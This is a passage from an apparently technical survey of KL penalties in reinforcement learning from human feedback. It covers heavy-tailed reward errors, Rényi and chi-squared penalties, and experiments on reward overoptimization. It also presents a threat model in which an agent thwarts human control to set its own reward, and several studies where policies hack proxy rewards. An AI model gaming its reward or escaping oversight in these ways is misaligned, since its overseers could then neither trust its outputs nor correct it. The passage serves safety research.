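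Theorems 1 and 3 do not assume that error is independent of true value. Theorem 4 and the threshold results do, but Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. They give an example in which average true value falls back to zero as the reward threshold rises, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. True value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the mean get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored exactly. A very high reward then almost always belongs to an output near the mean with a large positive error, because outputs whose true value is that high are even rarer.

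Dependence between error and value may also explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality falls when training optimizes a proxy too far, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with a large error tend to have features people dislike.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) treats dependent errors in more detail. It studies best-of-n selection when true reward has a fixed range, as it does for answers that are either right or wrong. The winner's quality depends on how strongly an extremely high score indicates a good answer. With normal errors, the evidence strengthens as the score rises, so the winner's quality approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the evidence stops strengthening at some point and quality levels off. For example,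 if half of all answers are correct, a correct answer's true reward is one point higher than a wrong one's, and the errors have a scale of 1, then the winner is correct at most 73% of the time, however large n is. With Student's t errors, an extreme score is almost no evidence of a good answer, and the winner is eventually no better than a random draw.

All of this assumes the errors are equally large for good and bad answers. When they are largest for bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random, because the highest scores come mostly from bad answers with large errors. In one simulation where best-of-n went wrong, the reward still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time. A reward model can therefore do well on the usual accuracy tests and still lead to bad answers under strong optimization.

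### Whether training would find such policies

Theorem 3 shows that low-divergence policies with enormous rewards exist, but not that reinforcement learning finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which leaves room for true value to improve. The table suggests another obstacle, since a policy can learn to repeat an extreme error only after producing one. In the example, the reference model would need about 900 million samples to exceed 1,000 once and about 900 trillion to exceed 100,000, so the policies with the smallest divergence are the hardest to find by sampling.

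Training can reach an extreme output gradually if smaller versions of the same error also raise the reward. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it used the word at a very high rate, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The KL penalty did not prevent this collapse, though the error was artificial and Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it. The overuse of "the" was also much more conspicuous than the behavior in the theorem, where the policy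 exploits the error on a small fraction of its outputs and otherwise looks normal.

They also argue that a fixed KL budget would not help much. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits a reward error, and how extreme that error is. A more extreme error uses more KL, so the policy must save KL elsewhere by exploiting the error less often or letting quality slip. Once most of the reward comes from the error, exploiting it less often loses a lot of reward, while letting quality slip loses very little. They present this outcome as likely but do not prove it.

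The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, such as the pass-or-fail checks often used in training with verifiable rewards. Strictly, it does not apply to any language model, because a model with a finite context has finitely many possible outputs and therefore a highest reward. In practice, what matters is whether the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Developers can also clip or compress a reward, but this introduces an error when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its developers clipped the profits it learns from. A bounded reward can also be wrong. If a faulty check passes a wrong answer, the answer earns the full reward, and with β = 0.1 its odds can rise by a factor of about 22,000.

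### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were close to normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short sequences generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, and these scores looked approximately normal. The second test is more relevant because the theorem concerns rewards under a realistic reference model.

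Random sampling rarely finds outputs with extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best string scored 2.24, compared with roughly −0.33 for ordinary Llama output, but Llama would almost never write it because its log probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced the string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain about 0.026 in reward. Having Llama write about 1.7 million drafts and keeping the best one corresponds to the same divergence and would raise the reward far more.

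That is a good sign for the penalty, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also optimized for high reward and ended up with strings that are extremely improbable under Llama, whereas the theorem's dangerous case is fluent text that a language model rarely writes and that scores much too high.

Sampling can also miss rare outputs. An output that the reference model writes once in a million times had only a 1.6% chance of appearing among the 16,000 Llama samples, yet a policy within a realistic KL budget could produce it often. Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this. Best-of-n is sensitive mainly to the top 1/n of scores, so two reward models that differ only in the top millionth look the same until n approaches a million. A finite set of samples therefore can't show that the tail beyond it is harmless.

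Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, a common tool that judges the weight of a tail from the largest values in a sample. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that using only the most extreme values reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested a related method on toxicity scores for the output of four open models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to make its tail much heavier, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000 prompts. The scores also looked strongly heavy-tailed at first, but this came from squeezing them into a range from 0 to 1. Among the top 1% of one model's scores, the squeezing instead made the tail look unusually short. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, the tails were light. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues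 neither fitted a parametric model to the tail nor checked that their estimates were stable.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also suggests light tails. It models the scores for a given prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions, which has a light tail, and there is some empirical support for this model.

The shape of the scores is only indirect evidence about the errors. Gui and colleagues tested for errors more directly, using tasks with checkable answers. Across 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, best-of-n rarely got worse as n increased, and all the failures were in code generation. Each prompt had only 32 answers, so the test reaches only to about the top 3% of scores. In a second test with 256 answers per problem, no reward model failed when given both the question and the answer. When the researchers withheld the question, the accuracy of one model's selections on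 mathematics problems peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. On present evidence, extreme errors are uncommon at the selection pressures researchers have tested, but nobody has measured the tail at the one-in-a-billion level, where the theorem's policies operate.

### Penalties that punish large ratios

Because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, it barely registers an output that has become 91 billion times likelier but is still rare. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio and takes the logarithm afterward:

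D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α−1)) · ln E[(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1)],

where the average runs over the policy's outputs and the order α is greater than 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity that a quantilizer caps. At orders in between, one enormous ratio can dominate the average even if the policy rarely produces the output.

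In the Student's t example, raising the threshold from 100 to 100,000 lowers the KL divergence from 1.05 nats to 0.0024, but it increases the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 9.1 nats to 16.0. For any policy, the gain in mean reward is at most the reward's standard deviation times √(e^D − 1), where D is the order-2 divergence, so a gain of 15 requires at least 4.3 nats. Best-of-n has nearly the same divergence under both measures, since it cannot make any output more than n times likelier. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats and a Rényi divergence of order 2 of at most 6.2.

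Zhang and colleagues also derived the best policy under a Rényi limit. A KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Under a Rényi limit, the factor grows only as a power of the reward's excess over some threshold, and outputs below the threshold get zero probability. At order 2, the factor is proportional to that excess, so it is 1,000 times as large for an output 1,000 points above the threshold as for one 1 point above it. With a KL penalty and β = 1, it would be e^999 times as large.

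Their main guarantee covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal tails and 1 to exponential tails, while tails with θ below 1 can be heavy. The gain in proxy reward over the reference model is then at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + K)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the reward and K depends only on α and θ. A fixed Rényi budget therefore rules out an unlimited reward, which a KL budget does not. The bound is loose, however. It stays well above zero even when the policy is identical to the reference model, so it says little about small departures. Student's t has a power-law tail, which is too heavy for the theorem, although the square-root bound above covers the case with 3 degrees of freedom because its variance is finite. And like the KL results, the guarantee limits only the proxy reward, which may still be wrong about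 the outputs that the policy favors.

Zhang and colleagues ran their stress tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that they first trained to follow instructions. They then applied reinforcement learning with a small reward model as the proxy, and judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Rewards from common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the team had to create heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of any two answers but makes extreme rewards much larger.

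With the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and leveled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards produced the same difference between the penalties, as did a test in which the policy exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

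These results fit the theory, but another reward model, not people, judged the outputs. All runs also used the same coefficient, β = 1. Because the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a different kind. A larger KL coefficient might give some of the same advantage, at least where the rewards have a practical maximum.

Penalties based on the chi-squared divergence work in much the same way, because the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that chi-squared is the natural measure for learned rewards. They prove that it bounds how much accuracy a reward model can lose between the reference model's outputs and another policy's outputs. This is a version of the premise that reward errors do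 little harm near the reference model, and the proof requires distance to be measured by chi-squared divergence.

Their method penalizes chi-squared and KL divergence together. If rewards range from 0 to R, no output can become more than roughly 1 + R/β times likelier under the best policy, whereas KL alone allows a factor of about e^(R/β). They illustrate the difference with a choice among four actions. The reference model picks a decent action, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, are so rare that the training data may never include them. The fourth action is worth 0. With no data on the rare pair, the reward model may confuse them and give the worthless one a score of 1. If the reference model picks that worthless action once in 2,000 times and β is 0.072, the best policy picks it 50% of the time under a KL penalty and about 0.4% of the time under the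 combined penalty.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has a built-in KL penalty. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline. At a standard setting, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%. With a regularization coefficient ten times smaller and four passes through the data, the new method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. In simulated environments designed to invite reward hacking, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that chi-squared penalties on state-visit frequencies often led to higher true reward than KL penalties did.

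This protection also limits rare good outputs, because the penalty depends on how much likelier an output has become, not on whether it is good. With a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the success rate from one in a million to 2.2%. Under the combined penalty of Huang and colleagues, the success rate rises only to about nine in a million.

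## Proofs and tests on a reference model that only imitates

The calculations and proofs so far concern how far a policy can move from its reference model. The safety argument requires the policy to stay close to what people would do, which the reference model only predicts. Cohen and colleagues proved that the KL penalty can therefore be unreliable even when the reference model is an ideal predictor. They also looked for this problem in a real language model and proposed a different kind of reference model that would avoid it.

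### Close to the model, far from the people

Pretraining raises the probability a model gives to human-written text. This amounts to minimizing KL(τ‖π₀), where τ is the distribution of human behavior and π₀ is the reference model. The KL penalty limits KL(π‖π₀), where π is the policy. The safety argument holds only if KL(π‖τ) is small, and small values of KL(τ‖π₀) and KL(π‖π₀) do not guarantee that.

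Suppose people never take a certain action, and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.5%. KL(τ‖π₀) is then 0.005 nats, so by the standard of pretraining the model is a very good imitation. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. A policy that takes the action every time is only 5.3 nats from the model. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL(π‖τ) can be infinite however small KL(π‖π₀) and KL(τ‖π₀) are.

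A line of algebra locates the problem:

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖π₀) + Σ π(y) · ln(π₀(y)/τ(y)).

The penalty controls only the first term. The second term measures how much more likely the reference model is to produce an output than people are, averaged over the policy's outputs. Pretraining tests the reference model on outputs that people produce, but reinforcement learning selects the policy's outputs for their reward.

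Pretraining data may also be the wrong kind of information for closing the gap. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves guarantees for a student model that learns to keep KL(student‖teacher) small, the direction that matters here. In every setting it covers, the student has access to at least the probability the teacher gave to the action taken, and the teacher must give nonzero probability to anything the student might do. Another language model can meet both conditions, but people cannot report the probability with which they chose a word, and there are things they would never do.

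### Why a careful imitator leaves room for simple plans

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could be generating the data and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations start with more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive and takes the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can do this in full, but theorists use it as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

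In the theorem, the imitator has watched trusted people act and predicts what they would do next. An agent continues from the same history h and tries to maximize a utility function U, such as the sum of its future rewards. Let E be an event that has never happened before and has just occurred. For any target v below the best value the agent could expect, some policy exceeds v, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most

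0.69 · [K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d] nats,

where ξ(h) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history and d is a constant. (Cohen and colleagues print a constant about twice as large as 0.69, but their proof supports the smaller one.) The divergence therefore depends on how long it takes to describe the utility function, the event and a threshold. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved.

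For each program in the imitator's mixture, the proof constructs a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows a near-optimal policy, which it finds by search. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Since E has never happened, both have predicted every past action equally well, so past data has not changed the ratio of their weights. The variants together therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. Once E happens, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it, so the natural log of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's is at most about 0.69Δ.

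The threshold term takes few bits, even for a long history with a tiny probability. The search uses the threshold, v·ξ(h), to test whether a policy is good enough. This product is even smaller than the history's probability, but we can choose v so that it is a power of two and the policy found is still worth at least half the optimum. The program then only needs to store the exponent. For a history with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000, the exponent takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends. Each further bit of precision roughly halves the shortfall from the optimum.

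The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. Cohen and colleagues call it small, but its value depends on the choice of programming language, so the theorem gives no usable number for a real system. A description of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of plain text, would correspond to 693 nats. That is far more than the 10 or 20 nats that a policy might use on one reply. Averaged over ten million tokens, however, it is only 0.00007 nats per token, and the total does not grow however long the agent runs after the event.

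Stricter penalties don't remove the problem. Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can make a rare output billions of times likelier with almost no KL divergence. A cap on the likelihood ratio, or a Rényi penalty, blocks such policies. But the policy in this theorem makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times likelier than the imitator does, so a ratio cap of 2^Δ allows it, just as a KL budget of 0.69Δ nats does.

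Even if the agent starts in a familiar situation, it can copy the imitator exactly, with zero KL divergence, until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then use its whole KL budget.

The result implies danger only under further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose utility is the sum of the rewards it observes. They suppose that the agent can permanently secure near-maximal reward only by thwarting human control and setting the reward signal directly, and that it is clever enough to recognize this. They find this setting fairly plausible and cite earlier arguments for it. If a safe policy could also earn near-maximal reward, the theorem would still hold but would not imply a catastrophe.

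### Why more data helps so slowly

More training data should make the imitator more like the people it imitates, and developers might then allow a larger KL budget. In the theorem, however, the amount of data matters only through its effect on the complexity of the next unprecedented event. As experience accumulates, the simplest events have already happened, and the remaining ones take longer to describe. For example, the simplest unprecedented event in a person's second month of life is simpler than any unprecedented event that happens to them decades later.

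Cohen and colleagues proved in Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come after time t grows more slowly with t than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event, because some later step always has a short description, such as ten to the power of a billion.

Such a step may lie far beyond any agent's lifetime, but nearer milestones also have short descriptions. The next power of two is 2^20 after a million steps and 2^40 after a trillion. In binary, the exponent 20 takes five digits and 40 takes six. A millionfold increase in data thus adds about one bit to the event's description, so developers could safely raise the KL budget by 0.7 nats.

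A language model probably does not become less certain about human behavior just because its token count reaches a round number. As a practical analogy, Cohen and colleagues use self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

Measurements on base models support the same conclusion. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares how unpredictable human text and a model's own text are to the model, across four model families with up to about 70 billion parameters. The average surprise per token stays roughly constant over a passage of human text, but rises as the model's own text gets longer, a sign that errors accumulate.

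On Wikipedia articles and stories, this gap barely shrank as the models grew. Cao and colleagues estimate that reducing it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster on programming problems. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a language model occasionally generates something it saw only once in training, and the unfamiliar context disrupts the text that follows. Larger datasets always contain new rare items, and prose has more of them than code.

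This gap is an average difference in predictability, so it does not measure how much probability a model gives to plans people would never follow. It does show that larger models can remain imperfect imitations of people in much the same way as smaller ones.

### The silent teacher

The experiment described earlier, in which a teacher learned to say nothing, also tested this theory. Both the teacher's reference model and the student were Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without instruction training. A small classifier, DistilBERT, scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the conversation ended at 256 tokens. The teacher's objective was the total score. An empty reply scored 0.5, and silent turns use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation.

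The network was designed to enforce the KL budget over the whole conversation. At each token, it set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, starting at one-sixteenth, and mixed its own output with Mixtral's probabilities to match that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the silent teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more replies. Most of the KL from that switch was also added only once. A limit of 10 nats was too small for it to change the spacing or make empty replies certain, but it still used almost all of the 10 nats to move toward silence, with moderate success. The proof predicts this pattern, in which switching to a simple behavior adds KL once and continuing it adds very little. The pattern also explains why silence became no rarer when the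 researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens.

They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

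The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. More optimization made the teaching worse and simpler, and 10 nats were enough to cause most of the quality loss.

Cohen and colleagues also use the result to argue that the teacher had moved further from people than from Mixtral. If a policy is always silent and stays within 10 nats of its reference model, that model must give silence a probability of at least one in 22,026. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the teacher diverged by more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, but not from Mixtral. This is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations. Mixtral also predicts documents of every kind, and a blank dialogue template or a badly formatted transcript might look like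 a silent teacher.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The student always answered with nearly its most likely reply, which probably made it stay silent more reliably than a real student would. The learned behavior was dull and condescending rather than dangerous.

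More importantly, the experiment tested only part of the argument, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The argument has four steps: an imitator gives some probability to things people would never do, reinforcement learning amplifies that probability, near-optimal policies are simple, and an imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behavior. The silent teacher illustrates every step except the third. Silence was simple and probably close to optimal, but its being close to optimal was not what made it simple. In a harder task, the best policy might need a long description, and the KL divergence could then be large too.

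In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker changes slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The faulty reward model corresponds to the classifier, and the KL limit corresponds to the limit on how much the image may change. The commenter suggested requiring outputs to look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary, because outputs that look ordinary token by token might still have a strange summary. This idea has not been tested.

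In another exchange in the discussion, one commenter argued that if past rewards are a good guide to reward in a new situation, past human behavior is probably a good guide to normal behavior there too. The reply was that rewards extend further to new situations than behavior does, since one can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria by steps that no person would think to take. If so, imitating people more closely would be safer but would also rule out more of what developers want.

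### Why a limit on total variation is worse

Cohen and colleagues also compared KL divergence with total variation distance to see whether KL is the wrong measure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one set of outputs. They proved that under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, even when the reference policy is the trusted people themselves.

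Total variation distance counts probability moved onto any output equally, whether the reference model produces that output often or never. A distance of 0.1 lets a policy take the highest-reward action 10% of the time, even if the reference gives it no probability. A KL limit of 0.1 nats lets the policy take an action at most 1.2% of the time if the reference takes it once in a million times, and never if the reference never takes it. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and change the reference model.

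### An imitator that asks for help

Their replacement comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps only the most credible of the programs that might describe the people, instead of averaging over all of them, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the programs it keeps gives it. Suppose three credible programs disagree as follows.

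| Action | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Stop | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 80%, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary average with equal weights would have given "disable the alarm" a probability of 3.3%, which reinforcement learning could then increase.

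A parameter α sets which programs count as credible. The imitator ranks programs by their current weight and keeps a program if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that program and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the initial weight of the program that truly describes the people, that program stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the people do. In the algebra above, the term for overrating can no longer be positive, so any policy within a given number of nats of the imitator is also within that number of nats of the people. If the people would never do something, a policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator never does it either. Cohen and colleagues would replace "wouldn't" with "mightn't" in the ordinary principle, which gives the paper its title, *RL, But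 Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

The guarantee requires a very small α. Nobody knows the initial weight of the correct program, so developers would have to estimate it. The 2021 paper suggests setting α a few orders of magnitude below that estimate. If the program took 100 bits to write, 99% confidence would require α below about 10^(−32). A smaller α keeps more programs in the set, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

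Those requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubed request probabilities over all time is finite. That still allows the total number of requests to grow as the two-thirds power of the number of steps, so an imitator that ran for 100 times as long might make about 22 times as many requests. Cohen and colleagues concede that the need for human oversight may be a significant drawback, and that staying close to human behavior could limit superhuman ability.

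The larger obstacle is that this imitator, like Solomonoff induction, is intractable, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They think an ensemble of models might be a step toward it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

### Related guarantees since 2025

Two later proposals keep the idea of asking for help but drop the KL penalty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts on its own when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over the whole run, which is stricter than a low average risk per step. This approach depends on a distance measure that correctly identifies familiar situations.

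*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses uncertainty to make an agent cautious. The same kind of uncertainty defeats the KL penalty, because it leads an imitator to give some probability to strange behavior. The agent is a Bayesian reward maximizer that always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new. When something unprecedented happens, it cannot rule out that −L will follow, so its expected reward falls, and if it falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, and learns to perform at least as well as its best mentor.

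Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event E until a mentor has done so. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L required. Their upper limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L, so protection against complex events could mean many more interruptions. If short programs describe the mentors, the agent never takes an action that all of them would avoid, which is close to the guarantee for the pessimistic imitator. Short programs can't describe human mentors, so with them the protection covers only events that are simple to describe. The agent avoids harmless new events as well as harmful ones, and it is not computable. They report no experiments.

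*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that developers can run today. It combines several models, at least s of which should be safe, though nobody needs to know which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it declines to answer. The chance of any kind of unsafe output is then at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. With s = 1, accepted outputs appear in proportion to the lowest probability that any model gives them, which is the same rule the pessimistic imitator uses.

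Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It declined 37% of the time with one round and never with four. But the two ordinary sources were samples from the same model, so they assigned the same probabilities to images. Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. The method would then almost always decline. It also cannot remove an error that all the models share. If several models trained on similar web text all gave too much probability to a silent teacher, their consensus would too.

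## Experiments that track true reward as the policy moves away

During ordinary training, developers cannot see how far a policy can move from its reference model before quality starts to fall. They can measure the proxy reward at every step, but paying people to judge outputs throughout training would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model compares pairs of outputs, a smaller proxy model learns from the comparisons, and the policy is trained to maximize the proxy's score. Because the policy is never trained on the gold score, researchers can treat that score as the true reward and check it at any point.

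The setup copies real RLHF on a smaller scale. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likens a small model that imitates a powerful gold model to a large reward model that imitates human judgment.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually without a KL penalty so that the policy could drift freely.

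The proxy score kept climbing as the policy moved away, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. By the reinforcement learning formula, a policy loses all the true reward it gained once its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak. For best-of-n, the factor is 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very near that point.

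One question in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a small proxy reward model was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes. The tornado sentence had a proxy score of 0.90, compared with 0.23 for "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a KL budget that is safe for one model will remain safe for a more capable one, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

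### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak in true reward depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

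Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can then raise the average true reward by at most σ·√(2K), which is about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no evidence about any others. The best of 2M normal draws is only about σ·√(2·ln 2M) above the average, so a KL budget much larger than ln 2M brings no further gain and makes it easier for the policy to exploit errors in the proxy.

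The largest dataset in their experiments had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If comparisons on one prompt give no information about the others, each prompt has 600 relevant answers, and the useful budget is about 6.4 nats. If every comparison is informative about every prompt, the budget is about 13.3 nats. Either way, ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the reference model's answers. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. This is a good argument for having a KL budget and keeping it small, since even a very large increase in data justifies only a slightly larger budget.

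More comparisons help most if they cover what the policy currently writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of training a new proxy at each of k equal stages. If the constants stay the same and the distances d add up across stages, the final gold score is higher by β·d·log k and peaks at k times the distance. They did not test this estimate, and they expect it to fail when k is large.

### What the KL penalty added

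In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient. Policies that had moved the same distance had the same gold score whatever the coefficient, though the penalized ones had higher proxy scores. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the drift from the initial model. For unclear reasons, this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. This is consistent with Hilton's view that developers could drop the KL term if they tuned the step size. Gao and colleagues also warn that small, well-aimed changes can make a policy unsafe even when it stays close to the initial model.

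Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. As proxies, they trained smaller language models to predict its grades. The proxy in the KL test was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that graded answers without reasoning first. Its agreement with the gold judge on held-out answers was 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

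Liu and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy showed similar reward hacking at every setting, and its gold grade fell during training.

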